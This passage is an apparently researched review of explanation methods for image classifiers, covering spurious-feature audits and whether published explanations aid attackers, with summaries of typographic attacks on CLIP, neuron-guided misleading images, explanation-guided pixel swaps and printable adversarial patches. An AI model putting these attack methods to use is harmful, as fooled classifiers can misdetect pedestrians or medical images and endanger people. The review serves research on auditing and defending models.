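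Cohen and colleagues conclude that the classifier introduced this second link. The autoencoder could also be responsible, if it tends to change the mouth whenever it changes the nose. One check counts against that explanation, at least for eyebrows. For one face, an edit aimed at "smiling" barely changed the eyebrows (a relative change of 0.01). When the researchers built a biased classifier by adding 0.3 times the eyebrow score to the smiling score, the relative change rose to 0.97. The method can therefore detect a planted bias, but the relative change doesn't measure the bias's size, since the eyebrow score had less than a third of the smiling score's weight.

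The results for blond hair point to the same problem. Classifiers trained on CelebA tend to use sex as a cue for blond hair. Cohen and colleagues tested classifiers on blond men and on women with other hair colors, for whom this cue fails. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, an ordinary classifier scored only 0.77, while a version trained to ignore sex scored 0.93, so the ordinary classifier's bias was substantial. But the relative change between "blond hair" and "male" was small for both, at −0.081 for the ordinary classifier and −0.039 for the other, so an auditor who looked only for large values could have missed the bias.

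### Audits of 2025 and 2026

All of these audits date from 2023 or earlier, so their counts describe the networks of that time. More recent work has mostly looked at newer designs and at the weaknesses of saliency maps. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) studies networks that divide a picture into patches, called tokens. Its method discards tokens to find the ones that most affect the prediction. In large experiments on ImageNet, with networks trained both with and without labels, the training method strongly affected how much a network relied on core and other features. An auditor therefore can't assume that two networks of the same design share flaws.

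In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell red fives from green eights. A saliency map can't show whether such a network uses color or shape, because both occupy the same pixels. They transferred part of the network's activations into CLIP and compared the result with captions that described colors and shapes. This identified color as the main cue, and shape after they retrained the network on gray digits. Because this is a toy problem with a planted bias, the result is only weak evidence of how the method would perform on photographs.

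*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) changes the regions that explanation maps mark inside a trained network, without retraining it, to test whether they affect its performance. This guards against a map that looks convincing but marks something the network doesn't need.

### Is a list of flaws also a list of things to insert?

Someone who wants to fool a classifier can read a public catalogue of spurious features. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that networks relying on such features are especially vulnerable to attackers who collect them, while Singla and Feizi foresee no negative consequences from their work. How useful a catalogue is to an attacker depends on whether adding a listed feature to an image changes the prediction. The studies tested this less often than a reader would think from their headline numbers.

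| Study | What the researchers did | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | Added noise to regions with a listed feature | 4 | Accuracy fell about as much as with noise on the object |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | Collected photographs with the feature but not the object | 77 | Scores from 0.630 to 0.951, where 1 is perfect |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | Found 30 more such photographs without using a model to select them | 1 | 21 of the 30 got the wrong label that the feature predicted |
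| Neuhaus and colleagues | Used an image generator to add features to other pictures | 1 | The examples shown changed to the intended class |
| Anders and colleagues | Pasted artifacts into test pictures | 1 | Large loss of accuracy for some artifacts, almost none for others |

The broadest test covered 77 models and showed that the flaws are widespread. A model can score high and have a serious problem. One strong network scored 0.93 for "quill" but gave that label to more than 70 percent of pictures that showed handwriting and no quill. For "puck", the figure was 100 percent.

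But the spurious feature was already in these photographs and often filled much of the picture, whereas an attacker usually has to insert a feature that overcomes the evidence for the correct class. Neuhaus and colleagues also chose photographs that at least two of four classifiers had already mislabeled, so the spurious features seem to cause errors more reliably than they do. They did find photographs of bees on a feeder that four networks labeled "hummingbird", so a spurious feature can sometimes outweigh a real object.

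Only two of the tests added a recognizable feature to a picture, and each used a single network. Neuhaus and colleagues used the image generator to get the label "freight car" by adding graffiti and "fireboat" by adding a water jet. The generator used the classifier's gradients to directly increase the classifier's confidence in the target class, so the visible feature may not be the only cause of the new label. An attacker would also need white-box access to repeat the procedure.

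Anders and colleagues pasted artifacts into pictures, which is closer to what an attacker with a simple image editor could do. A pattern of jigsaw pieces greatly reduced VGG-16's accuracy, but the watermark from the garbage truck pictures hardly affected it, even though the clustering had identified both. A catalogue of such artifacts therefore gives an attacker candidates to try, but many of them may not work.

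This reply to the objection also weakens the auditor's side. In the tests on skin lesions and faces, where mistakes would matter most to people, Anders and colleagues added the artifact to the network's activations rather than to the photographs. They didn't measure how often a real band-aid beside a melanoma would make the network call it harmless. Measuring this would show both how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how many patients it puts at risk when nobody does.

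## The case that explanation methods help attackers

An attacker who uses pixel noise has to compute the noise and control the image file. A typical ImageNet network takes in about 150,000 numbers for each picture. An explanation can replace a search over all of them with a short list of ordinary objects, which anyone can put in front of a camera without optimizing anything. For example, an attacker who knows that a classifier links igloos with clean rooms may need only a picture of an igloo.

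Finding a link of this kind may take full access to the model, but once a researcher publishes it, people without that access can try it. The argument that explanations help attackers is strongest when the published link is simple and works on many models.

### Attacks with pen and paper

The simplest example involves written words. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied individual neurons in a version of CLIP. They looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most and generated synthetic images to activate it further. Many neurons responded to a concept in several forms. One fired for spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another fired for piggy banks, the words "price" and "cheap", and a row of dollar signs.

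If writing can activate the same neuron as an object, a written word might be enough to change the classifier's answer. The researchers called this a typographic attack. They first tried it by putting handwritten labels on household objects such as an apple, and then measured it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A program printed a word or symbol at eight fixed positions on each picture, changing about 7 to 8 percent of the pixels. An attack counted as a success if the target class became the classifier's top answer. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives these results:

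| Target class | Text added | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | Inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | Trying out class names | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | Inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | Inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

Studying the neurons produced attack text that isn't part of a class name, but "shark" worked better than two of the three attacks found that way, and choosing it required no explanation method. The idea for typographic attacks came partly from Alec Radford, who developed CLIP. Goh and colleagues credit him with first noticing that the model was learning to read and with proposing the attacks as a research topic. The neuron study helped explain the weakness and made it public.

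The same inspection also revealed social bias that an auditor would want to know about. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the work, describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

Typographic attacks still work. *SCAM* (2025) tested models on photographs of objects with real handwritten labels. One of OpenAI's CLIP models recognized 99 percent of the objects when they had no misleading label and 40 percent when they had one. One version of SigLIP, a similar kind of model from Google, did much better, falling only from 99.7 to 87.3 percent. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies these attacks on household robots, puts the average drop in the SCAM tests at 26 percent across 99 models. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that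 larger systems that use CLIP to process pictures are also vulnerable.

### How a neuron in CLIP affects the answer

Goh and colleagues had to inspect neurons by eye, which limits how many overlaps a person can find. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) automated this work in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* and used the results to mass-produce misleading pictures.

They mainly studied a 12-layer CLIP model that cuts each picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. An extra token, the class token, gathers information from the patches and becomes the model's output. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and neurons, which then process each token separately.

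A neuron's direct effect is whatever it adds to the class token that goes straight to the output. In CLIP, this is almost the same for every picture, so researchers learn little from it. A neuron's indirect effect is the total change in the output when a researcher replaces the neuron's activation with its average. This can be misleading because many neurons encode the same concept, and others make up for the missing one.

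Gandelsman and colleagues measured a third quantity, the second-order effect. This is the part of a neuron's contribution that later attention heads pick up and carry directly to the output. Leaving out some technical corrections, the second-order effect of neuron *n* on picture *I* is

$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_h \sum_i a_i^h(I)\, p_i^n(I)\, \left(P\,W^h w^n\right)$$

The sums run over every head *h* in the later layers and every token *i*. The neuron's activation at a token is $p_i^n$, and $a_i^h$ is the share of the head's attention on that token. The part in parentheses is the same for every picture. It applies the head's transformation $W^h$ to the neuron's output direction $w^n$, then uses $P$ to convert the result into the space that CLIP uses for both pictures and text.

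To test whether second-order effects matter, the researchers replaced those of all the neurons in one layer with their averages. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6 percent, compared with 52.3 percent when they did the same with the indirect effects. Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2 percent of pictures. In those pictures, the effect pointed in roughly the same direction, so the researchers could describe the neuron by one direction, $r_n$, and a strength that varies from picture to picture.

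### Turning a direction into words

Because $r_n$ lies in the space that pictures and text share, words can describe it:

$$r_n \approx \sum_j \gamma_j^n\, t_j$$

Here $t_j$ is CLIP's representation of word *j*, and $\gamma_j^n$ is the weight of that word for neuron *n*. The sum is called sparse because the program gives a nonzero weight to at most 128 of the 30,000 most common English words. Weights can be negative. With 128 words or phrases for each neuron, the approximation nearly restored the model's original accuracy.

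The top four words for one neuron were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet" (a convertible car), and the pictures on which it had the largest effect showed cars and boats. The neuron is polysemantic, so when a yacht activates it, it pushes the output toward both yachts and cars. Other evidence in the picture usually determines which label the classifier chooses, but if many neurons share the same overlap, a boat could count as evidence for a car.

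Grass and cows go together in photographs, so an attacker could think of grass without any explanation method. A person would be unlikely to guess which concepts overlap inside a polysemantic neuron, because the overlap doesn't have to reflect anything in the world and may just result from how the network stores its concepts.

### From overlapping words to misleading pictures

To find words that might make CLIP confuse two classes, Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted its representation of the true class from that of the wrong one. They called the difference *v* and picked the 100 neurons whose directions were most closely aligned with it, for or against. They then gave every word a score:

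$$\text{score}_j = \sum_n \gamma_j^n\, \langle v, r_n \rangle$$

The term in angle brackets is positive if the neuron pushes toward the wrong class and negative if it pushes toward the true class. Suppose the word "fence" has a weight of 0.4 in a neuron that pushes toward "deer" with strength 0.5, and a weight of 0.1 in a neuron that pushes toward "dog" with strength 0.2. The score of "fence" for turning dogs into deer is then 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.18.

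The researchers took the highest-scoring words, leaving out synonyms of the wrong class. A language model wrote short scene descriptions that combined these words with the name of the true class, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures. For example, "elephant" was linked to "dog", so a picture of a cat with an elephant might fool a classifier choosing between cats and dogs.

They tested five pairs of classes, with 100 pictures per pair, and repeated each experiment three times. They also ran the procedure with random neurons, with words derived from indirect effects, and with the words whose representations were closest to *v*, which requires no analysis of neurons. The table shows the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled the classifier, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

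| True class → wrong class | Second-order effects | Closest words | Random neurons | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 ± 0.5 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 6.3 ± 4.8 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 ± 4.5 | 5.0 ± 2.9 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 1.0 ± 1.4 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 ± 4.5 | 1.3 ± 0.9 | 1.3 ± 1.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 2.8 ± 3.7 |

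The second-order method had the highest average for every pair. Across the five pairs, 9.7 out of 100 of its pictures fooled the classifier, compared with 2.1 for the method that used the closest words. Both methods used the same language model and image generator, so this comparison is the most direct evidence that an explanation gives an attacker an additional advantage.

The advantage is clear for dogs and deer and for ships and trucks. For the other three pairs, the result's one-standard-deviation range overlaps with that of at least one alternative. With only three runs per pair, those differences could be partly chance. Even for dogs and deer, more than three quarters of the pictures failed to fool the classifier.

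The setting also made the attack easier. The classifier had only two labels, so it couldn't label a picture "elephant". A classifier with more classes might label the picture as the added object, as one network did with Mu and Andreas's igloo. The instructions to the language model also allowed signs with writing. CLIP responds strongly to writing, so some pictures may have worked partly as typographic attacks. Gandelsman and colleagues do show heatmaps in which the added objects contributed most to the error, but only for selected examples.

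The process also wasn't fully automatic. Someone had to remove pictures that showed the wrong class or lacked the true one, because labeling a picture "deer" isn't an error if it really contains a deer. An attacker would have to do the same. The researchers also made pictures of stop signs that CLIP classified as yield signs, which would be a more serious error, but they give no success rate for these. All the pictures came from an image generator, so the results don't show that photographs of similar real scenes would fool the model.

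Gandelsman and colleagues expect better language and image models to raise the success rate, because some failures came from descriptions or pictures that left out the required elements. The attack can also fail because the method ignores interactions between CLIP's neurons. A neuron that pushes toward the wrong class may stay inactive when another neuron is already responding to the true class.

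### What pixel attacks can do without an explanation

An attacker with access to CLIP's gradients has a much more reliable option. Days after OpenAI published its neuron study, Fort showed in *Pixels still beat text* that pixel noise could usually make CLIP choose another class in fewer than 100 steps. Changes too faint to notice worked even on pictures with a handwritten sticker naming the true class, although those stickers had raised CLIP's accuracy on a standard set of 10,000 small pictures from 87.4 to 100 percent. Fort gives examples rather than a success rate, but the attacks required no knowledge of what any neuron does.

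For gradient saliency maps, the explanation and the attack are nearly the same calculation. Liu and colleagues show this in their 2020 survey of attacks and defenses. Near a picture $x_0$, the probability of class *c* is roughly

$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + w_c \cdot (x - x_0)$$

where $w_c$ is the gradient. A saliency map displays the size of the numbers in $w_c$, because a large number means that a small change to that pixel matters. Moving the picture in the direction $-w_c$ lowers the probability of the correct class as quickly as possible. A well-known attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the same gradient but keeps only the sign of each number and changes every pixel by the same small amount.

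Suppose a picture has three pixels and $w_c$ is (0.6, −0.1, 0.3). The map marks the first pixel as the most important. The attack darkens the first and third pixels slightly and brightens the second. Both come from $w_c$, so an attacker who can compute $w_c$ gains nothing by drawing the map first.

Both techniques need white-box access to the target model or a similar one, and pixel noise works poorly when photographed. The sticker is conspicuous, but it needs no gradients and still works when photographed.

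### When the service supplies the explanation

Black-box attackers, who can see only a model's outputs, get extra information if the service also returns an explanation with each answer. *XSub* (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024) tests how much this could help them. It uses SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features of the input, here the pixels. The attack replaces the pixel that matters most for the correct answer with the most important pixel from a picture of another class. It needs only a small, fixed number of queries, whereas many black-box attacks keep querying until they succeed.

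On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, swapping one pixel changed the label 10.3 percent of the time. Exaggerating the change up to a hundredfold raised this to 79.6 percent, but the exaggerated swap would be hard to use in a real attack because it can produce values that an ordinary image file can't store. For example, if the original pixel has a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the replacement has 0.6, a hundredfold exaggeration produces 10.5. Swapping 90 pixels with much less exaggeration succeeded 96 percent of the time, but it visibly altered nearly a tenth of the picture.

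Vu and colleagues compared their attack with an earlier explanation-guided one, which had succeeded 28.9 percent of the time against black-box models. They didn't test the same exaggerated change at a random pixel, so it's unclear how much of their attack's success comes from the explanation and how much from the extreme pixel value.

The evidence is better outside image classification. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021), explanations helped attackers choose which features to alter, and the models' accuracy under attack fell by a further 13.4 percent on average. But a feature in those tests could be a yes-or-no entry, which is much easier to change than the contents of a photograph.

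Withholding explanations wouldn't necessarily stop such attacks. *SoK* (2026), a review of how explanations help attackers extract private data from models, distinguishes attacks that need an explanation from the service from attacks where the attacker derives one from the model's predictions. Attackers can also derive explanations for image classifiers, since RISE and similar methods need only the model's outputs. These methods take thousands of queries, however, so a service that returns a saliency map mainly saves the attacker time and money.

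Attackers can also save queries without an explanation of the model they are attacking. Forcing a particular wrong label usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries when the service returns only labels, according to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025). The researchers used CLIP, a public model, as a stand-in for the target and prepared a pattern that gave an existing attack a better starting point. The average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the test pictures needed no more than 12.

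### Choosing where to put a patch

Recent attacks on vision models more often use explanations as an aid than as the main method. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that causes errors when it appears in a picture, and its effect depends partly on its position. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) uses a Grad-CAM map from a substitute network to place a patch over the region that most influences the classification. *IAP* (2025) computes the map on the target model and combines it with a search for places where people are unlikely to notice the patch.

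A much simpler aid can provide some of the same benefit. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, used a separate program to outline objects in pictures and placed the patch where it covered the most of an object. This placement method requires no access to the target. On four standard networks, one patch covering about 5 percent of the picture succeeded 52 percent of the time on average, compared with 45 percent when placed at random.

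On one of those networks, the position the program chose worked for 46 percent of the pictures, but at least one position worked for 84 percent. A good explanation of the target might close part of that gap. Kimhi and colleagues didn't test saliency maps, so their results can't show whether one would work better than the simple outline.

Other recent work combines attacks and explanations for different purposes. *eXIAA* (2025) makes small changes to a picture to alter its explanation, which could mislead an auditor. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) targets the concepts a network detects and proposes this as a way to make networks more robust. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) starts from a concept that the user supplies as a set of pictures, so it doesn't require explaining the classifier first.

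### Transfer and attacks outside the laboratory

An attacker who can't inspect the target needs a weakness that carries over from a model they can inspect. The typographic weakness carries over to varying degrees, because many models learn from captioned pictures that contain writing. The accidental overlaps inside individual neurons may not, since a retrained CLIP could pair boats with something other than cars. Gandelsman and colleagues didn't report whether their pictures fooled other models, so their method currently looks most useful against a system built on a public encoder that the attacker can download. Many products use such encoders, so this is still a realistic target.

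An attacker with the necessary skills needs only modest computing power. All the experiments in the second-order study ran on a single data-center graphics processor, and the attack required no training. But an attacker may not need to analyze neurons to design a subtle typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* describes SceneTAP, which uses a language model to choose what text to add to a scene and where to put it so that it looks natural. SceneTAP misled leading models in physical settings as well as in image files.

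Explanations of the typographic weakness have since helped defenders too. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates the parts of CLIP that respond to writing and suppresses them, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with five versions of the model. These defenses depend on knowing which components do the reading, whereas the attack required knowing only that CLIP can read.

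None of these studies documents an attack outside a laboratory that involved an explanation method. OpenAI's heading "Attacks in the wild" refers to photographs of handwritten text that its own researchers used. The real attacks in NIST's report relied on masks, deepfakes and simple image edits. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that explanations haven't helped real attackers, because a misleading label or object in a picture doesn't show how someone chose it.

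## The case that attacking a classifier is a way to protect it

Some researchers see auditing and attacking a classifier as a single activity, while both arguments so far treat them as separate uses of an explanation. An explanation is a claim about which features a classifier relies on, and a direct way to test that claim is to use it to make the classifier fail. Someone who correctly predicts that adding a traffic light to an image will change the label from "bee" to "fly" probably understands something about how the network works, and has also found a flaw that its developers can try to repair.

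This view has a formal basis, because counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are both edited inputs that get a different answer from the classifier. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two formally equivalent and look for the difference in what they mean to people. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, accepts that one method can produce both, but separates them by their relation to the true label and by how close the edited input must stay to the original. An attack that uses recognizable features could therefore also serve as an explanation.

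### Optimizing a patch inside an image generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, which they released in 2021 and published in 2022. They took the idea from the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have eye-like spots that startle predators. The spots work on many predators and from many angles, and a person can easily describe them. The researchers wanted attacks on classifiers with the same properties.

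Their main target was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To make the attacks, they used BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture through a series of layers. The procedure for making an adversarial patch has five steps:

1. Generate a small picture, the patch.
2. Distort it at random, for example by blurring or rotating it, and paste it at a random place in a photograph, where it covers a sixteenth of the area.
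3. Measure the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong class, the target.
4. Use gradients to adjust the numbers inside the generator so that the next patch raises this confidence.
5. Repeat with other photographs, distortions and positions.

In simplified form, the program looks for the change δ to the generator's internal numbers that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[-\log p_{\text{target}}(x,t,l,\delta)\big] + R(\delta)$$

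Here $p_{\text{target}}$ is the classifier's confidence in the target class when the patch appears in photograph *x* with distortion *t* at position *l*, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all three. The program can't control any of them, so it has to find a patch that works in most conditions. The term *R* penalizes fine-grained patterns. The researchers could also add what they called a disguise, which was a set of terms that made the patch look realistic and resemble a different class from the target.

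People can describe the resulting patch because a generator produces it. A program that optimizes pixels directly can set each one separately, and tends to find fine patterns that look like noise. Changing the numbers inside a generator instead changes shapes, textures and objects, because the generator has learned to produce those. When Casper, Nadeau and colleagues made both kinds of patch to make a classifier mistake bees for flies, the pixel patch contained no coherent object, while the generator's patch showed colored circles.

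The patches were also effective. The researchers collected 250 disguised patches for each of seven versions of the method, and the version that optimized pixels directly was the weakest attack. As a baseline, they pasted in shrunken ordinary photographs of the target class, and the classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This baseline makes the patches harder to interpret. If a real photograph of the target has almost no effect, a successful patch must contain something stronger than an ordinary likeness. It could be an exaggerated version of features people see, or a pattern they overlook. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane, but it also had some of a pufferfish's coloring, which may have stood out more when the patch was small. If so, describing the patch as "a crane" would miss the feature that fooled the network.

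### From colored circles to a traffic light

To rule out hidden patterns, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues tested their descriptions with natural images. They optimized patches to make the network mistake any picture of one class for another, looked for motifs that resembled real objects, and pasted photographs of those objects into other photographs. Colored circles in the bee-to-fly patches suggested that the network treats a bee with colorful balls as a fly. They then tried a traffic light, which has colored circles but whose pixels had not been optimized to fool the network. Adding it to one picture moved the classifier from 55 percent confidence in "bee" to 97 percent in "fly".

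A simpler explanation method might not have suggested this. The researchers also generated images that activated the "fly" class as strongly as possible, and found little in them that resembled a traffic light. Those images show what the network associates with flies in general, which may differ from what the patches show, namely what moves its classification from bee to fly. Similarly, patches for turning Indian elephants into African elephants suggested adding a blue object, but the images generated for the two elephant classes did not.

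The traffic light is good evidence that the circles mattered, but the way the researchers chose their examples makes the strength of that evidence hard to judge. For most of the attacks, they tried up to ten natural objects, pasted the chosen one into 50 pictures, and showed the six in which confidence in the target rose most. If an arbitrary object had a one-in-ten chance of seeming to confirm a description, someone who tried ten objects would find at least one apparent confirmation about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The bee picture was also an easy case, because the classifier was initially only 55 percent sure of the right answer.

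One of the four attacks failed. It was meant to make the classifier label traffic lights as flies, but the group acknowledged in a later paper that the examples didn't cause this error. The researchers had included the attack mainly to show that the useful features depend on the starting picture.

They also tested whether patches work outside a computer. They made 100 disguised patches, printed the ten with the highest average confidence, and photographed each patch next to each of nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. Across the 90 photographs, the classifier's mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. The patches lost less than half of their effect when printed, but the results varied widely. The photographs reuse the same ten patches and nine objects, so they amount to fewer than 90 independent tests.

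An attacker would also choose the ten best patches, so 0.312 is a reasonable estimate of what a careful attacker could achieve against this network. But an auditor who wants to know how often the method gives a correct explanation also needs to see the failures.

### Automating the search

A person had to study the patches and think of a traffic light. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper and colleagues automated this step with a program called SNAFUE. It makes synthetic patches with an image generator, as before. It runs these patches and 265,457 natural pictures through the network under attack, a ResNet-18, and compares their activations in the layer before the class scores. It keeps the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most like those of a synthetic patch, leaving out any for which the network ranks the target class in its top ten.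 Finally, it pastes each of these pictures into 50 photographs and selects the ten pictures that most raise the network's confidence in the target class.

After reproducing the nine earlier copy-paste attacks they knew of on ImageNet classifiers, the researchers ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse. Many of the results were easy to describe:

- Cats made the network label envelopes as cartons.
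- Young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles.
- Red and orange cars pushed it toward "fiddler crab".

Casper and colleagues attribute the first two errors to biases in the training data and the third to the way this network represents pictures.

Only 6.9 percent of the 50,000 selected pictures caused the intended error at least half of the time, compared with 10.4 percent of crops from photographs of the target class, screened in the same proportion. An attacker who only wants a particular wrong label might do better by pasting in part of the target object. SNAFUE's pictures are more useful to an auditor because they can reveal errors the auditor may not expect, such as a picture of a cat suggesting "carton."

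The attacks were even less successful between unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make the network label clothing as traffic-related objects, because a vehicle that fails to recognize a pedestrian could kill someone. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked at least half the time, although 54 percent worked on at least one picture.

Automation also weakens the argument that a successful attack validates an explanation. In the manual version, a person describes the flaw and then tests the description, whereas SNAFUE selects pictures because they fool the classifier, and a person describes them afterward. The description "cats turn envelopes into cartons" may be right, but it still has to be tested on new pictures of cats. Some sets of pictures had no obvious theme, and others had several. In an attack that made the classifier mistake one breed of dog for another, the pictures shared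 brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, so nobody could tell by looking which of these mattered.

Even a skilled observer may struggle with such pictures. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted flaws in a network. Feature-level attacks and SNAFUE were among the most helpful methods for finding them, but no single method led people to the right answer more than half the time.

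### Testing a description on new pictures

In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) kept the step in which a person learns something from an attack and tries it elsewhere. Their program optimizes a few black curves that fool the classifier when drawn on a picture. With three curves, it succeeded on 247 of 400 pictures. Twenty volunteers then copied those drawings freehand, and 208 of the copies still worked. The copies were inexact, so the attack couldn't have depended on the precise value of every pixel.

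The researchers described what they saw in a sentence, such as "three small circles turn a helicopter into an airplane". They then drew circles on other helicopters, and the classifier made the same mistake. This is the right kind of test, but they report only examples. They studied two networks, and at most 27 percent of the drawings that fooled one also fooled the other, so the descriptions probably apply to a particular network more than to helicopters in general.

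More recent work tests descriptions without trying to cause an error. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, built around a language model, that proposes what a classifier relies on, then runs experiments by generating and editing pictures. When it reaches a conclusion, a second language model describes new pictures that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. An image generator makes the pictures, and the program checks how the classifier scores them. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, the program revises its conclusion and tries again.

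This test is stricter than a collection of successful attacks because it also counts wrong predictions. Li and colleagues used ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, and reported the share of correct predictions. On 130 models with known dependencies, the predictions improved with each round of revision. The method was less reliable on models that accepted either of two cues. It found both in only one of five such models, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

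It also revealed dependencies in widely used models. CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognize teachers, and YOLOv8, which locates objects in pictures, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. An auditor can confirm such a finding without attacking the model, but the result can still do harm, because the pictures expected to score low also show how to avoid detection, in this case by staying away from crosswalks.

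*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changes recognizable features inside the network instead of in the picture. This can show that a feature affects the output, but an attacker who controls only the picture would still need a way to produce the same change.

### Attacks that succeed without an explanation

An attack can succeed without an understanding of the classifier, so success is not strong evidence of understanding. This is true of attacks that add pixel noise, and now also of attacks that make visible, natural changes. *NatADiff* (2025) guides an image generator toward pictures that combine the true class with a wrong one. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the classifier's confidence scores. A language model suggests ordinary edits to a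 photograph, such as a new background, different weather or another material, and an image editor makes them. The program records which edits lowered confidence in the correct class, combines the best ones, and prompts the language model for more.

This attack fooled eight classifiers 77.9 to 97.7 percent of the time, using at most 100 queries per picture. Successful attacks took 6 to 14 queries on average. A language model checked that the main object was still recognizable, though a person might sometimes have disagreed.

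Some of the program's human-readable instructions describe a more general weakness. Song and colleagues reused the instructions on 21,500 new pictures of the same classes. Classifiers mislabeled 42 to 44 percent of the edited pictures on average, compared with 27 to 31 percent when the instructions came from a version without the guided search. These figures seem to include pictures that the classifiers would have mislabeled without any edit, so the gap between the versions is more informative than the totals. An instruction that works on new pictures predicts failure but doesn't identify the feature responsible, and Song and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

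A successful attack is therefore evidence for an explanation only if the explanation predicted something that trial and error would not. The traffic light partly meets this standard, because a person chose it for its colored circles. As with the igloo, comparing it with other objects and reporting every result would make the case much stronger.

### Whether publishing an attack protects anyone

Even a perfect explanation does not protect anyone until someone acts on it. Casper told the podcast AXRP (2023) that interpretability is useful for finding bugs and guiding their repair. The attacks above find bugs, but their success is not evidence that anyone will repair them.

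Casper, Nadeau and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their method, but reply that people have to understand threats before they can avoid them. Good evidence supports this. The two classifiers that Song and colleagues fooled most often had been trained to resist adversarial examples. They are older networks, which may explain part of the result, but developers who had prepared only for pixel noise would have been wrong to consider them safe. Secrecy might not have helped, because people had already evaded pornography filters by inserting other images into the pictures, so at least some attackers had discovered this approach themselves.

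The reply shows that defenders need to know about a threat, but that knowledge may not be enough. *Powering Up Capability Evaluations* (Casper, 2024) describes a decade-long arms race in which researchers introduced new defenses and others quickly broke them. If that pattern holds for feature-level attacks, each publication could help attackers immediately but help defenders only temporarily.

The reply also leaves open how much to publish. A developer needs to know that colored circles can turn a bee into a fly, but could learn this privately. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues released their code and patches that anyone can print, and encouraged readers to try them with a phone app. Publishing these makes sense by their own standard, because if an attack is the test of an explanation, other researchers have to be able to run it. The risk was also small, since the target was a public research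 network and mistaking a bee for a fly harms nobody. The case for publishing would be much weaker for a printable patch that hides pedestrians from a car already on the road.

The case for publication is stronger when the attack comes with a repair. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues report that training on their patches made networks more resistant to them, whereas Song and colleagues leave defenses to future work. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) presents a method that uses synthetic pictures to find the factors that mislead a model, retrains the model to correct for them, and repeats the audit until no important factor remains. In one test, the researchers used simple shapes and planted the flaws themselves. Such flaws are much easier to list and correct than the unexpected associations in a network trained on photographs.

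## Whether explanations find flaws that nobody was looking for

Auditors and attackers both need explanations that identify features the classifier relies on. The Clever Hans audits show that explanations can do this, but not how many flaws they miss, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in an ordinary network. Several groups have therefore planted flaws in networks and checked whether explanations lead people to them.

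### Planted signals in X-rays and dog photographs

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether an explanation would reveal a flaw that the user doesn't know about. In their example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the picture.

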